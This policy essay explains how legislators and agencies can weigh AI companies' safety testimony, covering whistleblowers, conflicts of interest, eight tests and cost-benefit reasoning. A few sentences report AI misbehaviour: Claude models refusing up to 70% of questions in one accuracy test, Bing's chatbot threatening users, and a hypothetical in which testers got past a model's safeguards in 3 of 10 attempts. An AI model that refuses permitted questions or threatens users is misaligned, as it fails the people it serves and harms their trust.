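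### Who exposes corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied what insiders gain and lose by speaking out. They identified who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Excluding the cases that a company's own management disclosed, employees exposed 17%, more than the auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%), whose job was to detect fraud. The media and industry regulators exposed about 13% each.

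Among these employees, 82% of those whose names became public said that they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed as a result. These risks make people less likely to speak up on a whim, but they also keep many who know something silent. Bot Mutiny cites reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Even if the dismissals were justified, they may have made others more cautious.

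Money encouraged people to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes a fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. This matters most in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14% elsewhere, and those who won rewards received about $47 million on average. The higher share in health care may also be because health workers find it easier to spot a false bill. Dyck and his colleagues found no sign that the rewards led to more frivolous cases.

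One of the New York bills would pay whistleblowers a share of the fines the city recovers from AI companies. The reward depends on proving a violation, so it gives employees a reason to bring documents and little reason to exaggerate the chance of extinction. It would pay nothing to someone who knows about a danger that involves no violation of the law.

### Rivals, suppliers and investors

Competitors have the expertise to find each other's mistakes and would profit from doing so. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, while OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. However, both companies had agreed to the exercise, and they tested only released models.

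Lawsuits can reveal more because they can force a company to hand over documents. Musk's case against OpenAI made public many internal messages and private notes by its president, Greg Brockman. These were mainly about control of the company rather than the safety of its models, but OpenAI is unlikely to have volunteered them at a hearing.

Rivals are much less help in exposing a weakness they share, as models of competing experts predict. No company would gain by telling a legislator that staff across the industry had stopped checking AI-written code carefully, but Coxon did not have that reason to keep quiet.

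Chip makers and cloud companies know who bought computing power and when it arrived. They could help check whether a chip shortage explains Anthropic's training delay. But Google and Amazon both supply Anthropic with chips and own shares in it, so a committee would probably have to ask for the delivery records.

Investors' interests depend on what they own. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, short sellers, who profit when the price falls, have a reason to search its filings for false claims. But they also profit if a false accusation lowers the price, so a legislator should rely on the documents they find, not their conclusions.

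Developers of open-weight models can show that an ability their competitors call too dangerous to release is already available to anyone, because other people can download the model and check. But these developers would lose business under strict rules, so they are poor witnesses on how much harm releasing a model will do.

### Academics, think tanks and campaign groups

Some people who don't sell AI get funding from people who do. In 2017 the think tank New America parted with a team that had praised a European fine against Google. Google, its chairman Eric Schmidt and his family's foundation had given New America more than $21 million since 1999. The think tank denied that Google had influenced the decision and blamed the team leader's conduct.

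Philanthropies that worry about AI risk deserve the same scrutiny. Politico reported in 2023 that RAND, a research institute, had helped to draft President Biden's executive order on AI and had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned that AI could cause a catastrophe. This doesn't prove that the foundation bought a conclusion. A foundation can have a large effect without asking for a particular conclusion, by funding people who already share its fears, much as tobacco companies may have looked for scientists who already doubted that smoke was harmful.

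Political ties can be harder to see than grants. In *The people building the most powerful AI* (2026), Brad Carson argued that Congress should act because insiders and chief executives now agreed about the danger. Fortune's author note lists only his job as president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group. He also helped found the Public First political groups, one of which received Anthropic's $40 million. His proposals for mandatory incident reports and guaranteed access for auditors may still be good, and they would bind Anthropic too. But readers should know about the connection when he presents Anthropic's agreement as a reason to act.

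Commitment to a cause can shape testimony even when no money is involved. Alli Finn of the AI Now Institute told Philadelphia's council that the institute wanted to "redirect the AI industry away from its current path" (Finn, 2025, *Public Policymaking on AI*). Disclosing this aim helps listeners allow for it, but a group with that aim is unlikely to report evidence that the current path is working.

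Critics of the industry also compete with one another, and they don't necessarily agree on what is wrong with it. At the New York hearing, EPIC, a privacy group, urged the council to deal with harms already affecting New Yorkers, while the former researchers talked about losing control of future systems. Each side has a reason to question the other's priorities, which is useful to a council with limited time.

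Academics can often judge whether a company's published method supports its conclusion, but they usually can't tell whether the company left out a test. Anyone with the same data can check the academics' reasoning. Businesses that use AI can testify from experience about how often a product fails in practice. At a New York State Senate hearing in January 2026, such businesses had their own panel, separate from industry (Gonzalez, 2026, *Hearing Report*).

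### Matching the witness to the claim

| Witness | Best placed to support | Poorly placed to support | Interests to ask about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former employees | Accusations about events they saw, and accounts of what colleagues believed | Claims about events after they left | Shares, contracts, new jobs, books |
| Current technical staff | What a test measured and how they ran it | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Shares, keeping the job |
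| Competitors | Flaws in products they have tested | That a practice common to the industry is safe | Sales they would win under a proposed rule |
| Chip makers and cloud companies | Who bought computing power, and when | How dangerous AI is | Sales, and shares in their customers |
| Open-weight developers | What people can already do with a free model | How much harm a release will cause | Exemptions they want |
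| Short sellers | Contradictions between a company's filings and its conduct | How serious a flaw is | The size and timing of their bets |
| Academics | Whether published evidence supports a conclusion | What a company left unpublished | Grants, free computing power, company jobs |
| Think tanks and campaign groups | Harms they have documented, and gaps in a bill | How urgent their cause is compared with others | Donors, political ties, earlier positions |
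| Business customers | How often a product fails in use | What unreleased models can do | Discounts and dependence on the supplier |

None of these witnesses is well placed to say how likely a catastrophe is. Former technical staff come closest, because some have worked with models that nobody outside the company has seen. But a council would learn more by asking them what they expect to go wrong in the next year. Coxon, for example, could say what kind of failure should appear if staff have stopped checking AI-written code. The companies would then have to find such failures in their records or explain why there were none.

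## Which tests should a legislator or agency apply?

A legislator or agency can judge a company's safety testimony by applying eight tests in order. The tests draw on theory, experiments and past cases, but no study has tested the sequence as a whole, and some parts have better support than others. For example, drug regulators have long experience of demanding that companies submit every trial, while only a handful of episodes support comparing a company's old and new positions.

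Suppose a frontier developer tells a Senate committee that AI models above a certain size could help people make biological weapons, and that nobody should train one without a federal licence. The developer measures size by training compute, the number of basic calculations used to train a model, and sets the limit at 10²⁶. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes this figure as the standard threshold for additional scrutiny.

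### 1. Separate facts, forecasts and remedies

The company's factual claim comes from a trial in which it gave 60 volunteers a planning exercise about one stage of making a weapon. Of the 30 who used the company's newest model, 18 succeeded, compared with 9 of the 30 who had only a search engine. The company forecasts that other models above 10²⁶ will be just as helpful, and it proposes the licence as a remedy.

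Records can confirm the trial, and tests of other models can support or undermine the forecast. Neither would show that a licence is better than another rule. A senator could ask which parts of the testimony are measurements, which are predictions, and which are recommendations.

The resulting list can mislead a committee that looks at nothing else, because the company chose what to put on it. This company didn't mention that its trial covered only one of the many stages of making a weapon.

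### 2. Ask who gains from each claim

The company would gain from the licence if competitors found it harder to get. The trial result is less clearly in the company's interest, since it might attract security customers but could also delay the model or lead to lawsuits. A good question for the company is "Which of your competitors would struggle most with this rule, and what would it cost you?" Opponents of the licence should have to say what they would save without it.

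The worry about licences is plausible. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023) note in *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* that occupational licensing can reduce employment and raise prices without necessarily improving quality. But this test can't rule out a licence, because the public may need one that the company would also profit from.

### 3. Ask whether the company would say the same if it were false

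A company that wanted the licence would probably give its general warning whether or not these models gave real help with weapons, so the warning might raise a senator's estimate of the probability that they do from 20% to only 27%. The trial result is harder to invent, because the volunteers and the staff who ran the trial would know if it were false.

The senator could ask, "What result would have convinced you that the model wasn't dangerous?" The company might produce a plan, dated before the trial, saying that equal scores in the two groups would be evidence against the danger. If the company can't name such a result, the trial could hardly have counted against its claim.

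The weakness of this test is that the senator has to guess how likely the company would be to give a false warning, and will probably guess higher for a company they dislike. It helps to imagine the same words coming from a company on the other side of the debate.

### 4. Look for admissions and real costs

Suppose the company also admits that the model is already on sale and that testers got past its safeguards in 3 of 10 attempts. This is a statement against interest, so it is easier to believe than a warning about AI in general. Suppose it also stopped selling the model to biology firms and lost a $40 million contract. It would be unlikely to give that up if it thought the model was harmless. A legislator or agency should ask what the company has stopped selling because of the danger and who can confirm it, as the lost customer can in this case.

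Both facts support what the company says about its model, but they don't support the licence, because the company gave up nothing by asking for one. The lost contract also shows only that the company believes the danger is real, and the company may be mistaken.

### 5. Compare the testimony with filings and past positions

Two years ago, the company called compute thresholds arbitrary. Its lobbying reports list AI licensing bills from March, and the trial that might have changed its mind didn't start until June. A senator could ask, "When did you first support a licence, and what had you learned by then?"

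If the company already supported the licence in March, it must have had a reason other than the trial, though that wouldn't weaken the trial result. But the reports don't give the company's position in March, so it may have been lobbying against licensing then. This test can also favour companies that ignore all new evidence, since their records will be perfectly consistent.

### 6. Demand the underlying data

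The most useful question may be "How many trials like this have you run, and will you give us all the results?" Suppose the company has run three, and in the two it didn't mention, 26 of 60 volunteers succeeded with the model and 19 of 60 without it. Across all three, the success rate was 49% with the model and 31% without. The company picked its most striking trial, but the model still seems to help.

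A government institute then repeats the trial with its own volunteers and gets a similar result. If that result is eight times as likely when the models give real help as when they don't, the senator's confidence that they do should rise from 27% to 75%. The senator should now give the company's warning considerable weight, mostly because the institute checked it.

Demands for data can backfire if companies respond by keeping fewer records. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a possible design fault could be used against them in court. A committee that receives no record of a danger therefore can't assume that nobody noticed one. A law requiring companies to document their risk assessments would make a missing record easier to interpret.

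### 7. Hear a witness with opposed interests

A second large developer would add little here, because it could also get a licence easily. A small company that releases open-weight models would be a better choice, because the licensing requirement could stop it from training larger ones.

Suppose the small company testifies that its own model, trained with only 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, helped volunteers almost as much. The company wants to show that the proposed line is in the wrong place, but it has also admitted that its own product may be dangerous, which makes the result more believable. Senators can look for more such admissions by asking an opposing witness, "Which of the company's claims do you accept?"

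An opponent may also know of research that the committee has missed. Tran and colleagues cite a study which found that only 5% of the scientific papers used by congressional committees and think tanks were cited by both sides of the partisan divide. The risk is that senators will assume the truth lies halfway between the two witnesses, or side with whoever argues better, often the company that can afford more preparation.

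### 8. Ask whether a remedy that suits the company less would work

The best argument for the licence is that it would leave most of the industry alone. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, only a few companies can carry out training runs of this size, and only once or twice a year. The paper predicts that the threshold will rise over time so that it still affects only a few systems.

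Dangerous models may instead fall below the licence's compute threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ calculations now would take between about 3 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁴ a year later, and the licence would no longer cover it. A developer can also train a smaller model and use more computation on each answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that this could reduce the training needed from 10²⁶ calculations to 10²⁴, and points out that existing thresholds don't account for it. Guha and colleagues add that a developer could combine several models that are each below the threshold.

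The threshold would therefore have to fall to keep up with the danger. It would then cover more small companies, and the large company that proposed the licence would be better protected from competition.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) is open to licensing, but only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches appear inadequate. The company hasn't shown that other approaches are inadequate here. A senator could ask, "Would you accept mandatory government testing of every model with this ability, however it was trained, and a government power to block its release?" This rule would cover both the company's model and the small competitor's, and nobody would need permission to train a harmless one. *Frontier AI Auditing* also warns against relying on training compute and defines frontier AI by how close its performance is to the best available.

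The company may have a good reason to propose a licence for training instead of a test at release, since the test would come too late if thieves could steal the model before then. *Frontier AI Regulation* makes a similar case for licensing development as well as release. The company would still have to show that a licence would stop thieves better than a security standard would.

The remedy a company likes least isn't always the best one. Guha and colleagues suggest that governments might deal with some weapons risks more easily by tightening the rules for laboratories that could help produce a weapon, a change that would cost AI companies nothing.

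The eight tests give the committee good reason to take the danger seriously but little reason to prefer the licence. The licence would probably also need a new law. The Hoover Institution notes that the June 2026 executive order on voluntary testing explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

### When a believable danger justifies acting

Credible testimony about a danger isn't enough to justify acting, because even a likely harm may be too small to warrant an expensive rule. A large enough harm can warrant one even if it is unlikely. A simple approach is to act when the probability of the harm, multiplied by its size, is greater than the cost of preventing it. If a disaster would do 1,000 units of harm and has a 5% chance of happening, the expected harm is 50 units, which justifies a measure that would prevent the disaster at a cost of 20 in the same units.

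In the licence example, the senator's 75% is the chance that the models give real help, which is much higher than the chance of an attack. If real help has one chance in 15 of leading to an attack, the chance of an attack is 5%. The government's repeat of the trial changed the decision, because the senator's earlier belief was 27%, which put the chance of an attack at 1.8% and the expected harm at 18, just too little to justify spending 20.

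Whether a measure is worth its cost depends heavily on the chance of an attack and the harm it would do. If an attack had a 1% chance of happening and would do 1,000 units of harm, the expected harm would be 10 units and the measure wouldn't be worth its cost. If the same attack would do 10,000 units of harm, the expected harm would be 100 units and the measure would be well worth its cost. A company that wants a rule can therefore make its case by exaggerating either number, so legislators should get both from someone else.

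Some experts reject this kind of estimate. Casper and colleagues quote the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that estimating the probability of risks from artificial general intelligence is meaningless because there is no past data to calibrate the predictions. That is a good reason to distrust precise figures, but a legislator still has to decide whether to act. A legislator who refuses to spend 20 to prevent a harm of 1,000 is acting as if the harm's probability were below 2%.

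Most rules prevent only part of the harm, so a legislator should also compare rules with each other. These figures are invented, and generous to the licence:

| Rule | Share of harm it prevents | Harm avoided, out of 50 | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for training above 10²⁶ | 60% | 30 | 40 | −10 |
| Mandatory testing, with a power to block release | 50% | 25 | 15 | +10 |
| Registration and incident reports | 10% | 5 | 2 | +3 |

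The licence prevents another 10% of the harm compared with testing, but costs 25 more. It would be the better choice if the expected harm were above 250, five times the senator's estimate. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is that much more likely or worse can reasonably support the licence, even if they distrust the company that proposed it.

### Why it can pay to gather evidence first

Doctors face a similar choice when they aren't sure that a patient is ill. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) works out two thresholds for the probability of illness. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the higher one, the doctor should treat without further tests. Between the two, the doctor should test first and use the result to decide whether to treat.

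Before the government trial, the senator's belief is 27%. Doing nothing has an expected cost of 18, and adopting the measure straight away costs 20. In this example, a rule requiring the company to hand over its model for the trial costs 2. The trial gives a positive result 80% of the time if the model gives real help and 10% of the time if it doesn't. If the senator adopts the measure only after a positive result, the total expected cost is about 11, including the cost of dangers that the trial misses.

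*The threshold model revisited* describes the simpler choice without a test, where the doctor treats the patient if the probability of disease is above a single threshold. In this example, that threshold is 30%. With the trial available, the senator's best choice is to order it if their belief is between about 10% and 59%. A rule for gathering evidence can therefore be worth adopting on testimony too weak to justify a stricter rule.

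This calculation assumes that waiting for the result does no harm. If an attack could happen during the trial, waiting would make sense for a narrower range of beliefs. The trial is also a waste of money if the senator would make the same decision whatever the result.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Policymakers often have to choose between acting early and waiting for more evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this an "evidence dilemma", because AI changes quickly while evidence about new risks emerges slowly. Acting early can produce useless or harmful rules, but waiting can leave people exposed to the danger.

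In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues argued that policymakers should adopt "highly committal" policies only when the evidence of risk meets a high standard. Strict rules based on a mistake could hold back useful technology without making anyone safer. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz went further, arguing that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. The trial in the licence example measures something close to this by comparing the model with a search engine.

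Casper and colleagues replied in February 2025 that too high a standard can prevent governments from getting the evidence they need. Companies can withhold it. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot sometimes threatened users in 2023. A good record can also be misleading when a disaster would be the first of its kind. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986.

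"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the paper's view, a lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to delay a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule, such as a duty to report tests. The paper lists 15 process measures, including registration, outside risk assessments and whistleblower protections. By its count, the US federal government had only one of them in place when the paper was written, a government AI institute.

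The two sides disagree less than they appear to. By July 2025, Bommasani and a larger group were recommending that governments encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, and protect outside researchers. They also proposed deciding in advance how policy should respond to particular evidence, so that people who disagree about the danger can still agree on a plan.

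Researchers still disagree about compute thresholds. Bommasani's group warned against relying entirely on training compute. Casper and colleagues think a compute threshold is good enough for registration, because the worst result is that some companies fill in unnecessary forms. That argument is mostly convincing, but they call the burden "practically negligible", and paperwork can be a real burden. Guha and colleagues point out that federal agencies struggled even to list their own uses of AI. Still, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, if set in the wrong place, would do much less damage by determining who files a report than by determining who may train a model.

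Casper and colleagues also objected that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had industry ties that it didn't disclose. One was a vice-president at Meta. Readers should have known this, and the group's 2025 article did list its authors' outside interests. But the 2024 article gave reasons for caution that anyone could examine.

### Objections to the tests

Krabbe and Walton (1993) argue in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!* that judging a claim by the motives of the person making it, which some people consider a fallacy, can be fair. In their example, Wilma argues that reports about acid rain are exaggerated, and Bob points out that she is a director of a coal company. Krabbe and Walton think Bob's point is fair because it gives Wilma the burden of showing that her view has other support. It becomes unfair if Bob treats it as settling the question. If Wilma can cite an independent investigation,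 for example, Bob should listen.

Wilma would also have a problem if she called acid rain serious, because Bob could ask why she worked for a company that caused it. AI companies are in the same position. Critics accuse them of protecting sales when they call their models safe, and of hypocrisy or regulatory capture when they call them dangerous. A committee can avoid this problem by telling the company in advance what evidence would meet the burden of proof, such as a successful repeat of its trial by a government institute.

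Aikin (2025), in *Three Puzzles with Ad Hominem Arguments*, similarly argues that a conflict of interest doesn't make a claim false but is a reason to look for other sources. A speaker's honesty can matter even when they give an argument, because listeners may depend on them to disclose contrary evidence. But Aikin would avoid arguments about motives when better evidence is available, because people tend to judge the relevance of such arguments by whether they damage an opponent or an ally. This bias is a good reason to ask about data before motives.

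A more serious objection is that a company may withhold a true warning if it expects senators to dismiss whatever it says. The tests reduce this problem by giving the company a way to earn belief, and by letting senators accept its warning without accepting its remedy. The problem remains for a small company that notices a real danger but can't afford a trial of 60 volunteers. A government institute could run the trial instead.

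Many committees also lack the staff to judge technical evidence. According to Guha and colleagues, fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs take government jobs. A lawyer with no technical training can still separate factual claims from proposed remedies, compare dates in lobbying reports and ask who would pay for a rule, but understanding the trial data takes an expert. Guha and colleagues recommend outside auditors under government supervision, warning that auditors hired by companies may approve whatever they see.

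### Five minutes at a hearing, or several months at an agency

A committee member with five minutes can't apply every test, but could ask four questions:

1. "How many times have you tested this, and will you send us every result by Friday?"
2. "Which part of your testimony is a prediction, and what would show that it was wrong?"
3. "What would your proposal cost you, and which competitor would it hurt most?"
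4. "Would you accept mandatory testing of your own models instead?"

If there is time for only one question, it should be the first. An answer such as "three" could be checked against the company's records. If the witness doesn't know, the member can ask for a written answer by a deadline.

An agency has months to work on a rule, and can do much more:

- **Separate the claims.** The agency can ask companies to list each factual claim with its evidence, and to name who paid for the studies they cite. Tran and colleagues mention research on tobacco rules in which opponents relied more than supporters on sources that had conflicts of interest or had not gone through peer review.
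- **Check the most important claim.** It can request every relevant trial, including abandoned ones, and ask a government institute to repeat the one that matters most to the rule.
- **Compare accounts.** It can put the company's comment next to its lobbying reports, its prospectus and its answers to other regulators, and ask about any differences.
- **Invite replies.** It can publish the evidence that is safe to release, give opponents a month to respond, and then let the company answer them.
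- **Cost the alternatives.** It can estimate the costs and benefits of at least two other remedies, including one that the company opposes.
- **Record what changed.** It can state which evidence led to which part of the final rule. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text, so a reference alone doesn't show that a comment had any influence.

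The agency should also decide in advance what evidence would change the rule. In the licence example, it could promise to relax the testing requirement if three new models in a row helped volunteers no more than a search engine did. It could also promise to consider requiring a licence if models kept passing the tests and then turned out to be dangerous.
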